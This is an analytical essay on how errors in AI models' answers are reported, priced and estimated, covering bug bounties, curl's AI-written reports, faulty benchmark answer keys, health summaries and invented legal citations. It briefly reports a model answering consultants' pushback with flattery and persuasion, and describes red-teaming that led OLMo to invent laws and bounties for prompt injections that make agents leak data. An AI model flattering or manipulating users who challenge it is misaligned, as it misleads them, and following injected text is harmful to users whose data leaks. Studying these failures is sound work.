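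The prize for the best single submission went to a report about simple factual errors. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, the winner recalls asking OLMo to summarise laws that did not exist, such as a Nevada bill on "AI Sanitation", for which OLMo supplied a bill number and a description. The report initially had eight such prompts, and the judges asked for 20 before they would consider it for a larger prize.

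The developers responded by changing the model card to rule out legal advice, which did not stop the model from inventing laws. McGregor and colleagues expect the change to make such harms much less likely among responsible users. That seems optimistic, because few people who ask a chatbot about the law will have read its model card.

McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review. They had legal experts for the reports that needed them, but had to require submissions in English because the judges struggled to grade answers in Japanese and Korean. They suspect they managed the judging partly because the contestants were so alike. Most were hackers who attacked the safeguards, and a broader public would send reports on many more subjects. They advise companies to consider prohibiting any use of a model if they are not prepared to judge reports about it. A lab that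 followed this advice would need doctors ready to triage reports before it let a chatbot answer medical questions.

### What the labs pay for now

OpenAI and Google do not normally pay for reports of wrong answers, however serious. Google opened a bounty for its AI products in 2025. The top standard reward is $20,000, for attacks that change a victim's account or data, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, and an outstanding report can earn up to $30,000. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* notes that hallucinations are not covered. Google said it does not believe such a programme is "the right format for addressing content-related issues", and it asks people to report those through the products.

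OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March, alongside an older one for conventional security flaws. The new bounty covers attacks in which text hijacks an AI agent and makes it leak a user's data, provided the attack works at least half the time. It also covers harmful actions an agent takes by itself, if the reporter can show that the harm is plausible and material. Other flaws may qualify case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A dangerously wrong drug dose could meet the first condition but would often fail the second, because there may be no single thing to repair. OpenAI's policy on numbering vulnerabilities for the public CVE catalogue explicitly excludes hallucinations.

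Anthropic has announced bounties for security flaws and for weaknesses in its safeguards, but apparently none for factual errors. Labs also hold contests for defeating safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), for example, offered up to $25,000. A doctor or historian who finds a false statement can still report it through an ordinary feedback form, but won't be paid.

### When machines write the reports

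Bounties depend on reports taking some effort to write. During 2025, curl received more and more AI-generated reports that the senders had apparently not checked. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg describes one in which the faulty function did not exist and the record of the crash was invented. The report was confident and polite, so a maintainer had to check the details to learn that nothing in it was real.

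A made-up example shows why people kept sending AI-written reports. Suppose each report takes two minutes to produce and one in 200 earns a $1,000 reward. The sender makes an average of $5 per report, or $150 an hour. If the maintainers need an hour to check each report, they spend an average of 200 hours for each valid flaw they find.

Stenberg tried several remedies, LWN reported. He added a question about AI use to the submission form, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. He banned reporters, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped somewhat. At the end of January 2026 curl ended its bounty, citing "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith" in a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Some AI-assisted reports had been good, though, and Stenberg knew of more than a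 hundred that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

curl also left HackerOne in February but returned in March, still without paying. The number of reports then doubled, and nearly all of them showed signs of AI, but the fabricated ones had largely disappeared. About 15 or 16% of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities, and others described real bugs that were not security problems.

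Stenberg attributes the improvement to changes in tooling rather than the end of the bounty. When asked what curl had changed, he replied as bagder (2026), "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". In a poll he ran, maintainers of dozens of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, noticed the same improvement. That supports his explanation, because they presumably hadn't all just ended a bounty. Ending curl's bounty may also have helped, since it meant nobody could make money from a fake report and it happened at about the same time as the change in tooling.

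Better reports created a different problem, because they take longer to assess than obvious nonsense. In October 2026 curl received about ten reports a day over one weekend and the days that followed, according to Stenberg's weekly message of 24 October. He had 13 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting. If each report takes four hours of work, the old rate of three or four a week required about 14 hours a week. Ten a day would require 280, or seven people working full time.

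Many reports are duplicates because different people run the same tools on the same code. AI is also still weak at judging whether a bug matters for security, so a reporter can find a real bug but misjudge how dangerous it is.

Some people told Stenberg to ignore any report written with AI. He answers in *ignore the slop* (2026) that these reports are now typically accurate, and that a real flaw is just as dangerous when AI finds it.

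So curl looked for ways to share the work. Since 26 October it has asked people to report all flaws of low or medium severity in public, as Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). More than 90% of recent submissions were below high severity. Anybody can now help assess the reports and write the advisories, although attackers can read the reports too. On 5 November, Anthropic's free scanning service, which curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one automated email. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that the service rated 44 of them low and one medium. In 2025, people took about three months to send that many reports.

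Other programmes have also cut back. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended its payments, and the Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards flaws in open-source projects, stopped taking submissions, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. In March, Google began to demand stronger proof for reports on open-source code, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). Google still paid out a record $17.1 million in bounties in 2025 and expects to spend more in 2026, though the payment for an individual bug may fall, according to SecurityWeek (2026). Lower payments make sense for flaws that AI has made easier to find. But AI's help in finding flaws doesn't reduce the work of checking a report, which now makes up more of the total effort.

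### Why a wrong answer is hard to price

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chromium and Firefox, points out that the value of a security report to a company depends partly on the chance that, without the report, an attacker would find the flaw before the company's own experts patch it. If that chance is 2% and an attack would cost $500,000, the report is worth about $10,000. Hunters may also be able to sell a serious flaw on the black market, which gives the company another reason to pay well.

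There is no black market for errors such as a wrong date for a battle. A wrong medical answer can do great harm to a patient, who may never connect it with the chatbot, so the lab has little basis for estimating the harm and may lose nothing from it.

Errors in a model's answers are also harder to check than security bugs. A maintainer can often run the code in a security report to see whether it does what the hunter says. But whether a medical answer is wrong may depend on the patient's age, other drugs and national guidelines, and historians may disagree about the causes of a war. The lab has to pay a specialist to decide, which could easily cost more than the reward.

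Wrong answers are also too easy to collect. Suppose a lab offered $50 for each one. Someone could put 4,000 factual questions with known answers to a model that gets 26% wrong, which was gpt-5-thinking-mini's rate on SimpleQA, and bill the lab $52,000 for 1,040 valid reports. The lab would learn almost nothing, because it already knew the error rate. It also couldn't easily limit the cost by paying only for new faults. Two reports about the same line of code are clearly duplicates, but two wrong dates in two biographies could count as one fault or two.

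The 2024 DEF CON contest avoided some of this by paying for reports of repeated errors. A report that a model invents laws in 20 out of 20 attempts is harder to mass-produce than one bad answer, and more useful to the developer. But the judges could call this a flaw only because it contradicted promises in the model card. A lab that wanted to buy such reports would have to state what its model should get right, in subjects such as medicine or history, and how often. It could also reward corrections in ways other than paying per error.

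Donald Knuth, a computer scientist, has for decades paid readers who find mistakes in his books. His text is fixed, and he knows the subject well enough to judge every report himself. Even so, Newsroom America reported on 29 November 2026 that he had temporarily stopped accepting reports because readers using language models were producing them faster than he could check them.

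## How reliable are the reports, and how many errors do they miss?

Unlike Knuth, who can judge reports about his own books, a lab has to rely on other people's judgement, and specialists are sometimes wrong about their own subject. The clearest evidence of this comes from exams for AI models. Experts write the questions and an answer key, and a program usually marks the model's answers against it. Every answer marked wrong is in effect a report of a model error. In 2025 and 2026, several groups checked whether such reports were true.

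### Mistakes in the answer keys

FrontierMath, an exam run by the research group Epoch AI, is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. By 12 June, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. In the hardest tier, it had corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems.

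Many of the mistakes were apparently mundane. In *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, the commentator abvx mentions lost signs, off-by-one answers, and correct ideas copied wrongly into the answer-checking code. GPT-5.5 reportedly found many of the mistakes. Epoch keeps all but twelve of the problems private, so outsiders had little chance to find the errors themselves.

Outsiders had a much better chance of finding errors in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from many fields. Its organisers ran a bug bounty after releasing it (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*), but many errors remained. The research organisation FutureHouse checked 321 chemistry and biology questions against the published literature, using some independent experts and an AI agent that searches papers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the literature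 contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the experts who reviewed questions for the exam had spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

The organisers' own estimates are lower. They audited samples of the questions and estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4%. For biology, chemistry and health, the rate was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from the rule for deciding that an answer is wrong. A lab that sorts reports has to choose such a rule too.

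In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues went through the whole exam with several teams of experts, who also compared the official answers with repeated attempts by AI models. They passed 668 questions unchanged and revised 1,143. A revision could be to a question's wording, so the 1,143 original answers weren't necessarily all wrong. The experts could not settle the other 689, more than a quarter of the exam, because they disagreed or because the question needed knowledge or assumptions they didn't have. They had time, pay and a written solution to work from, so a lab's triage staff would probably do no better with reports about equally hard questions.

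For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), physicists contributed 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would take a leading expert about a day or less. Many contributors adapted a calculation from one of their own recent papers, so they were working with familiar material. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right. Graders had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the contributors, the contributors found subtle errors in their own solutions, and every dispute was resolved in the model's favour. Chandra and colleagues don't say how many disputes there were.

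| Exam | Questions checked | Found faulty | Who or what found the faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 350 | 42% | AI-assisted review, then people |
| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology | 321 | About 29% | AI literature agent and independent experts |
| Humanity's Last Exam, all subjects | 2,500 | 46% revised, 28% unresolved | Teams of experts, with AI cross-checks |
| TheoPhysEval | 50 | "Several" | The contributors, after Astra's answers differed from theirs |

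### Better models make disagreement weaker evidence

The precision of a report depends on the model as well as the expert. Suppose a specialist gets 5% of questions wrong, the model gets a share $e$ wrong, and their mistakes are independent. Suppose also that when both are wrong, they give different answers. The share of their disagreements in which the model is wrong is then

$$\frac{e}{e+0.05-0.05e}.$$

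If the model gets 20% of questions wrong, 83% of the specialist's objections are right. If the model gets 1% wrong, only 17% of her objections are right, even though she is exactly as good as before.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found an even lower figure. They selected the 250 questions from four physics exams for which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. Physicists from the relevant subfields then determined why. In 143 cases, the question or the official answer was defective. In another 95, the model was right but the marking program had failed to recognise its answer. For example, one program gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt6)$ because the key had the equal value $\sqrt6P/18$. The model had made a real error in only 12 cases, or about 5%. Excluding the programs' mistakes, which no human expert made, the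 figure is 12 out of 155, or 8%.

The defects were often omissions that a specialist in the field might not notice. One problem, from a fifth exam, was to find the energy of a magnetic system, but it omitted which of two standard conventions to use. The two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. The problem's author presumably had one in mind and would have marked the other answer wrong. Outside experts can easily make the same mistake when they judge a chatbot's answer.

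Humanity's Last Exam probably increased its share of faulty questions by selecting ones that leading models failed, because a model's correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. If 50 of 1,000 submitted questions had wrong keys and models could solve 80% of the sound ones, removing every question the models passed would leave 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones. The faulty share would rise from 5% to 21%. Collecting only the answers that experts object to applies a similar filter.

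Real reports should be better than these figures suggest. Someone who writes an answer key does so before seeing the model's answer, whereas a doctor who reports an answer has read it and may have looked the matter up. The physicists in *TheoPhysEval* found their own mistakes once they had a reason to look again. A lab could therefore ask each reporter which step of the model's argument fails, as well as what the right answer is. This carries some risk, because an expert might drop a correct objection after reading a fluent but wrong argument. Ansari and colleagues' reviewers also saw the model's responses, which could have made some of their verdicts too lenient.

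Some real errors are so easy to confirm that they don't need a second opinion. One question asked for the sum of three factors. GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found the factors to be 48, 16 and 128, but in all four attempts it added their reciprocals instead of the factors.

### Estimating what nobody found

Most of these disputes began with an answer that somebody had marked wrong. A model's wrong answer that matches a mistake in the answer key gets full marks, and nobody looks at it again. Nobody rechecks a chatbot's wrong answer either if every reader believes it. So even if every report were correct, the reports would be little help in estimating recall, the share of all errors that they catch.

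Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back, then catching a second batch and seeing how many are already marked. This method, called capture–recapture, also works for errors if two groups search the same outputs without talking to each other.

Say that one team of doctors finds 40 errors in a batch of medical answers, a second team finds 30, and 12 errors are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it is equally good at finding all the others, then its 30 errors are 30% of the total. In general, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the two lists and $m$ for the overlap,

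$$N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}=\frac{40\times 30}{12}=100.$$

The teams know of $40+30-12=58$ errors, so about 42 remain that neither has seen. The first team's recall is 40%, the second's is 30%, and together they reach 58%.

This estimate is rough because the counts are small. A standard correction for small counts, $(n_1+1)(n_2+1)/(m+1)-1$, gives a total of 97 errors instead of 100, and the usual 95% interval is about 65 to 129. The number of unseen errors could therefore be from 7 to 71, even if every assumption holds.

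The assumption that usually fails is that all errors are equally easy to find. Here is a batch with 500 errors, of which 20 are easy and 480 are hard:

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the batch | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| First team finds | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Second team finds | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Both find, on average | 11.2 | 0.8 | 12 |

The two lists and their overlap are the same size as before, so the formula again gives 100, but this time there are 442 unseen errors instead of 42. Almost all the errors in the overlap are easy ones, which makes both teams look far more thorough than they are. The doctors could not tell from the three counts which of the two situations they are in. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) makes the general point that the method needs an assumption the data cannot test. If a model's errors vary as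 much as Wikipedia's hoaxes did, the estimate is best read as a minimum unless something else biases it upward.

False reports make the estimate too high. If 10 of the first team's 40 errors and 6 of the second team's 30 are not real errors, and none of these is on both lists, the lists shrink to 30 and 24, and the estimate drops from 100 to 60. A lab therefore has to confirm reports before counting them. It also has to decide when two reports describe the same error. If the staff fail to match four of the 12 shared errors, the estimate rises from 100 to 150.

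The estimate is also too high when the groups divide the work. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an attempt to count citations with two searches, one for labels and one for names. Only 21.4% of the citations by label also appeared in the search for names, partly because an author who cites by label doesn't need to cite by name as well. Cardiologists and pharmacists who each check their own part of an answer would similarly find few of the same errors.

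### The record in software inspection

Software engineers have used capture–recapture for decades to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected a document or a program. They use it mainly to decide whether to stop inspecting. Many defects have probably been missed if most of those found appear on only one person's list, and few if most appear on several lists.

The method has worked reasonably well for that purpose. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) cites evidence that it was more accurate than the main alternative, which fits a curve to the defects found so far. But the method needs at least four inspectors to give suitable estimates, and many model errors are never seen by even one competent reader. Even in "Ten advances", three of the ten chapters had only one outside assessment each, so there was no overlap to count.

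Later versions of the method relax the assumption of equal difficulty. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies the method to bug reports from crowds of paid testers. It sorts the versions by whether they let bugs differ in how easy they are to find and whether they let testers differ in skill. It cites a review that identified three versions as the most effective in software engineering, each of which allows one of these differences. None of them provides much information about a kind of error that no tester has found.

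According to Theodoro, the method fails when inspectors don't find errors independently. He also mentions a trial closer to AI, in which several language models looked for wrong labels in data. The intervals were valid but so wide that they were no more useful than a simple count of the errors found.

### Planting known errors

A more direct way to measure recall is to plant errors and count how many the specialists find. If they find 15 of 50, their recall is about 30%, with a 95% interval from roughly 19% to 44%. If they also find 60 real errors in the same material, the estimated total of real errors is $60/0.3=200$.

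Magnus tested Wikipedia this way with 36 false claims. For a model's answers, most of the work is writing fake errors that resemble the model's own in subject, style and difficulty. Specialists tend to invent mistakes that other specialists would spot. If each fake takes half an hour to write and check, 50 of them would take 25 hours before anyone starts looking for them. Using errors that real models have made and experts have already confirmed would be faster and more realistic.

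Planting errors in a live product is hard to justify. The lab would deceive people who came for help and never agreed to take part, and one of them might act on a false drug dose before the lab could correct it. A trivial error, such as the wrong birthplace for a minor composer, would do little harm, but few people would bother to report it, so the lab would learn little about how often people report dangerous errors.

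The lab can instead recruit specialists, tell them that some of the answers contain planted errors, and reveal which ones at the end. This harms no one, but people who know there are errors to find will look harder than a busy doctor asking a quick question. The result is therefore closer to an upper limit on what experts would notice, and it doesn't measure whether they would have reported the errors.

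Labs could use accidental faults to measure recall, the share of bad answers that users report, without planting errors. When a lab discovers that a fault has affected certain servers, it has a large set of degraded answers. If it can trace complaints to servers, as OpenAI arranged for Codex in October 2025, it can count how many of those answers users reported and subtract the number expected at the usual complaint rate. This would work under real conditions at almost no extra cost, but it covers only regressions, and users may react quite differently to a false statement in a well-written answer.

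### Checking a random sample

Specialists can also check a random sample of answers from real use. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million answers about medicines in a week. Pharmacists check 1,000 of them and find 30 wrong, which suggests about 300,000 wrong answers that week. If users submitted 600 valid reports, each about a different answer, they reported about 0.2% of the wrong answers.

That figure looks very low, but recall may be much higher if we count distinct mistakes instead of wrong answers. The 300,000 wrong answers might come from only 500 distinct mistakes, each repeated hundreds of times. If the 600 reports cover 200 of those mistakes, recall is 40%. Recall of distinct mistakes matters more to a lab that can fix a mistake everywhere at once, but it is much harder to calculate, because nobody can tell from a sample with 30 wrong answers how many distinct mistakes there are.

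At 15 minutes per answer, the audit takes pharmacists 250 hours, and every other field needs its own audit. Auditors also need permission to read people's conversations, or a way to remove identifying information while keeping the details needed to judge whether the answer was right.

Pharmacists make mistakes too. If they notice only 60% of the wrong answers and found 30, the sample contains 50. If they wrongly object to 1% of the good answers, they add about ten false alarms. A second, independent check helps with both problems, and the overlap between the two pharmacists' findings can show how much each one misses. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) compares its own method of estimating a defect rate with capture–recapture, which needs counts of the defects found by only the first inspector, by only the second, and by both. Here, too, the estimate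 will be too low if both pharmacists overlook the same errors, but at least nobody has selected the answers for being suspicious.

Random samples are poor at catching rare errors. If the pharmacists find no dangerous answers among 1,000, they can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% are dangerous. Out of 10 million answers, nearly 30,000 could still be dangerous. The lab can do better by sampling more heavily where mistakes are most harmful, such as questions about doses for children, and correcting for the uneven sampling when it calculates the overall rate.

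### Why a count of reports is not enough

It is unclear whether any lab has published an estimate of the share of bad answers that people outside the lab report. Anthropic's accounts of the faults in Claude and OpenAI's accounts of the April 2025 update and of Codex explain how complaints arrived and what engineers did with them, but none includes such an estimate.

Labs sometimes say how many reports they receive. The Codex team, for example, was triaging more than 100 a day. But that count doesn't show what share of the errors was reported, which could be half or one in 10,000. A lab that receives reports of 500 out of 1,000 errors understands its model better than one that receives reports of 100 out of 10,000, even though the second lab's record looks cleaner.

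Changes in the number of reports are also hard to interpret. If reports double, the model may have become worse, or the lab may have moved the report button somewhere more visible. Reports to curl doubled in 2026, presumably not because its code had become twice as bad. A fall in reports may not mean the model has improved, since experts who never hear back may stop writing.

The share of reports that a lab accepts doesn't show how many errors outsiders miss either. The judges at DEF CON accepted about 42% of submissions in 2023, which gives some indication only of the contestants' precision. To learn whether outsiders are finding a larger share of the errors, a lab would have to repeat the same kind of audit at regular intervals, with fresh random samples and the same rules for what counts as an error, and check each time how many of the errors outsiders had already reported.

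## Which fields and kinds of error go unchecked?

The share of errors that get reported differs greatly between subjects, so an average would hide those differences. Hundreds of people may read a proof that a lab has announced, while a wrong answer about somebody's tenancy may be read only by the person who asked, who didn't know the answer.

Five conditions largely decide whether an error meets a competent checker:

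1. Whether the output is public. McNeil (2026), in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?*, points out that nobody challenges the answers people get in private chats, because nobody else sees them.
2. How many specialists exist. Plenty of people can judge a short program, but far fewer can judge a specialised theorem.
3. What a check costs. Running a program can take seconds, while reading a long proof can take weeks.
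4. Which language the output is in. A checker has to read the language as well as know the subject, and in law or medicine often has to know the country too.
5. Whether anyone gains by reporting the error. An opponent in court does, but a doctor at the end of a shift probably doesn't.

The table applies these conditions to six fields. Entries marked with an asterisk rest on data or documented cases, and the others are inferences.

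| Field | Public? | Specialists | Cost of a check | Language and country | Who gains by reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Open-source code is*, company code isn't | Many | Often low, since people can run the code* | Much the same everywhere | Users whose work suffers*, and bounty hunters for security flaws* |
| Mathematics | Announced results are* | Few for each problem* | Minutes to weeks* | Much the same everywhere | People defending their own credit, and rivals* |
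| Medicine | Search summaries are*, chats aren't | Many, but few for each disease | Low for the right specialist*, higher if the answer depends on the patient | Drugs and normal ranges differ by country* | Charities*, but few doctors |
| Law | Many court filings are*, private advice isn't | Many, but each country needs its own | Low for an invented case, higher for a misread one* | Law differs by country | The opposing side* |
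| Local knowledge | Sometimes | Few for each place | Low for a local person | Often a less-used language | Hardly anyone |
| Personal advice | No | Often only the user knows the facts | High, and people may disagree about the answer | Any | Hardly anyone, and users may like the bad answer* |

People check announced mathematical results from AI models, even though specialists are scarce, because they can read the results and have reasons to object. Medicine has millions of specialists, but they see very few of the answers that models give to medical questions.

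### Health answers in AI Overviews

The Guardian's investigation of January 2026 found errors in Google's AI Overviews because it showed them to people who each knew one subject well. The newspaper ran a range of health searches and asked charities, medical experts and patient information groups to review the results, according to Search Engine Journal. Pancreatic Cancer UK said that advice to avoid high-fat foods was "completely incorrect". The Eve Appeal, a cancer charity, objected to a summary that listed the pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. The mental health charity Mind found "very dangerous advice" on psychosis and eating disorders.

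Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots. Its own clinicians had reviewed them and found that the information was often accurate and was supported by high-quality websites, according to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*. Google also defended its answer on pancreatic cancer, saying that the right advice on fatty foods depends on the patient, according to Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'*.

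Checking that a summary links to a good website is a weaker test than the one the charities applied. The liver summary drew on three American pages and one Indian page. Both countries use different standards from Britain's, so a page can be right for its own readers but wrong for a British patient. Google's summaries also don't always match their sources. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports an analysis in which one claim in nine had no support in the pages it cited.

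Google at first removed AI Overviews for only two questions about liver tests, and the Guardian reported that reworded searches still brought one up. Some hours after that report, independent checks found no AI Overview for any of those searches, according to Storyboard18, although Google still offered to answer them in its separate AI Mode.

Patient Information Forum, a membership body for people who produce health information, told Google about some of these errors before the Guardian did. British Liver Trust (2026) says it found the liver error in early 2025. By May the error was in the Forum's report *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, which about 70 health organisations had helped to prepare. The report also included the advice on pancreatic cancer and several of Mind's complaints. The Forum presented it to Google in July 2025, according to its *PIF to call for UK-wide framework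 for safe AI-generated health information*, but The Pharma Letter's *AI models providing health information must operate within a regulatory framework* gives the date as May.

The correction lag for the liver answers was therefore six to eight months, of which only the last ten days or so came after the Guardian's article. Answers of this kind had probably been visible for most of a year, but the same search can produce different summaries at different times, so nobody can show that any one summary stayed up throughout.

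People who knew the subject could easily recognise these errors. The Eve Appeal found one immediately when it searched for its own subject, according to Patient Information Forum's *The Eve Appeal shares concerns over Google AI search summaries*. But few of them had a reason to search for something they already knew. Lyme Disease Action discovered a false answer about antibiotic resistance only after an unrelated email made somebody curious. The MS Society's entry in the Forum's report says that a summary treating two separate forms of multiple sclerosis as successive stages was "only caught by chance".

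The MS Society then published a web page that answered the question directly, and Google's summary became correct. Outsiders can sometimes fix a search-based answer this way without waiting for the company. The charity doesn't consider this approach sustainable, since somebody has to find each error and write a page about it.

Patient Information Forum's *Nearly half of PIF members report misinformation in AI overviews* (2025) summarises a survey that 62 organisations answered between August and October 2025. Nearly half had seen errors about their own subject, and nearly one in ten had evidence that a user had been affected. The organisations that answered may have been the most worried, but some of those that reported no errors may never have looked.

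Doctors find errors too, usually when a patient repeats one. The Forum cites an international survey in which seven out of ten clinicians said they have had to correct misinformation from AI. Correcting an error helps that patient, but the company doesn't learn of it unless the doctor also reports it.

The charities could type a query into Google and see roughly what a patient would see, but they can't do that with a private chat, where the answer depends on everything the user has said. For chatbots, the better evidence comes from planned tests. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes a February 2025 audit of five chatbots, which found about half of their answers inaccurate or incomplete. Those models are now well out of date. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) reports results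 from a more recent version of the NOHARM benchmark, which uses 100 clinical cases and the judgement of 29 physicians. The benchmark found potential for severe harm in 8.9% of responses from the best model and 24.5% from the worst. These figures estimate what could happen if someone followed the advice, so the rate of actual harm is presumably much lower.

### Invented cases in court

Courts provide a much better public record. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI invented, mostly citations of cases that don't exist. He had identified 2,334 such decisions by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

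Legal opponents have an unusually strong reason to look for errors. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an early American case, lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that the airline's lawyers and the court challenged them. The lawyers who had cited the decisions at first stood by them and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

Even so, opposing lawyers miss some errors. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California court fined a lawyer $10,000 for invented citations and quotations but refused to award the other side its legal fees. The other side's lawyers had apparently not noticed the fabrications until the court raised them, ABA Journal reports. It was also the court that found the faulty citations in *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*. Another court warned that such errors may "persist undetected" and affect the outcome of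 a case unless lawyers flag them, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*.

An invented citation gets into Charlotin's database only if somebody files it, somebody looks it up, and a judge discusses it in a decision that Charlotin can find. A case that settles early may leave no such decision. Invented citations in a letter to a landlord, or in advice that persuades somebody not to sue, never come before a judge. Charlotin notes that the database does not cover all fake citations in court filings. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, adds that nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged.

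The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly credits better models, but part of the fall may come from delays in finding decisions. With 117 cases so far in the fourth quarter, the 2026 total is 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years. Yet the database had only about 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, more than 200 older decisions were added after 2025 ended. The counts for recent quarters may grow in the same way.

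The errors may also be getting harder to spot. In February 2026 a US appeals court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Somebody has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support the argument, whereas anyone with access to a legal database can find out that a case doesn't exist.

AI can help check legal citations, though it takes many steps. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) built a test of 1,300 excerpts, most of them from real legal briefs in which they had planted errors. With search tools, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors overall but only 52.8% of the wrong page references, and it took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 55%, implying that only about 41% of its objections were right. GPT-5 is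 no longer a leading model, and newer ones may do better, but some of its failures came from missing information. Page numbers in particular are often available only in commercial databases, which people without a lawyer can rarely afford.

### Whether people notice errors

Many errors go unchecked because users don't notice them. In the *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) experiment, people read chains of AI reasoning that contained planted mistakes. Those who trusted and agreed with the model more found fewer of the mistakes. People who missed a mistake trusted the flawed reasoning almost as much as others trusted sound reasoning. These results don't prove that trust makes people careless, because finding a mistake would also lower their trust.

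Missing steps were especially hard to detect. The researchers suggest that readers may fill in a gap without realising it, as they do when a friend leaves out an obvious premise.

Polished output seems to have a similar effect. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) studied beginners who used ChatGPT to make charts. The charts had an average of 2.4 design flaws, yet the participants were highly satisfied. Eight linked their trust to how clear the charts looked. Several said they didn't really trust AI with complicated data, but they rarely checked its work.

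Users' experience with AI strongly affects which failures they notice. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) grouped users by how skilfully they worked with AI and classed a failure as invisible if the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. The least fluent users had a failure rate of 24%, and 85.6% of their failures were invisible. The most fluent had a failure rate of 64%, but only 22.1% of their failures were invisible. Multiplying these figures gives visible failure rates of about 3.5% for the least fluent and 50% for the most fluent, and invisible failure rates of about 21% and 14%. A lab that relied on complaints would hear from the most fluent users about 14 times as often for the same amount of use, although the least fluent had more invisible failures.

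People who are fluent with AI don't necessarily know the subject they use it for, and professionals can meet resistance when they object to a model's answers. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study of Boston Consulting Group staff in which the model answered challenges with flattery and other kinds of persuasion, which increased as the consultants pushed back more.

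Professionals often miss errors in their ordinary work, including invented references in scientific papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,241 biology preprints containing suspicious references with their published journal versions. About 85.3% of the invented references remained after authors, reviewers and editors had worked on the papers. Reviewers could have looked up any of these titles in seconds, so they probably weren't checking references at all.

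### Less-used languages and local facts

The British charities' complaints show that AI models can get local information wrong even in English. A search for migraine treatments listed drugs that British patients can't get or that have other names in Britain. A search for a rare eye melanoma led to an old journal article, Wikipedia and an American organisation, but not to the current British guidelines. Britain has dozens of health charities that can notice such problems, but many smaller countries have far fewer.

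Models usually have less text to learn from in less-used languages, so they probably make more errors in them. Apparently nobody has published good figures on how often speakers report those errors. At the made-up rates from the earlier example, an error that appears only ten times a day in a smaller language would go unreported for an average of 10,000 days, or 27 years.

Reports that do arrive may be hard to judge. The organisers of the 2024 DEF CON contest had to require English for this reason, and a small Wikipedia edition can lack readers able to correct it. Zhao and colleagues note that automatic checks can mistake real references to non-English journals for invented ones, because the usual indexes don't list those journals.

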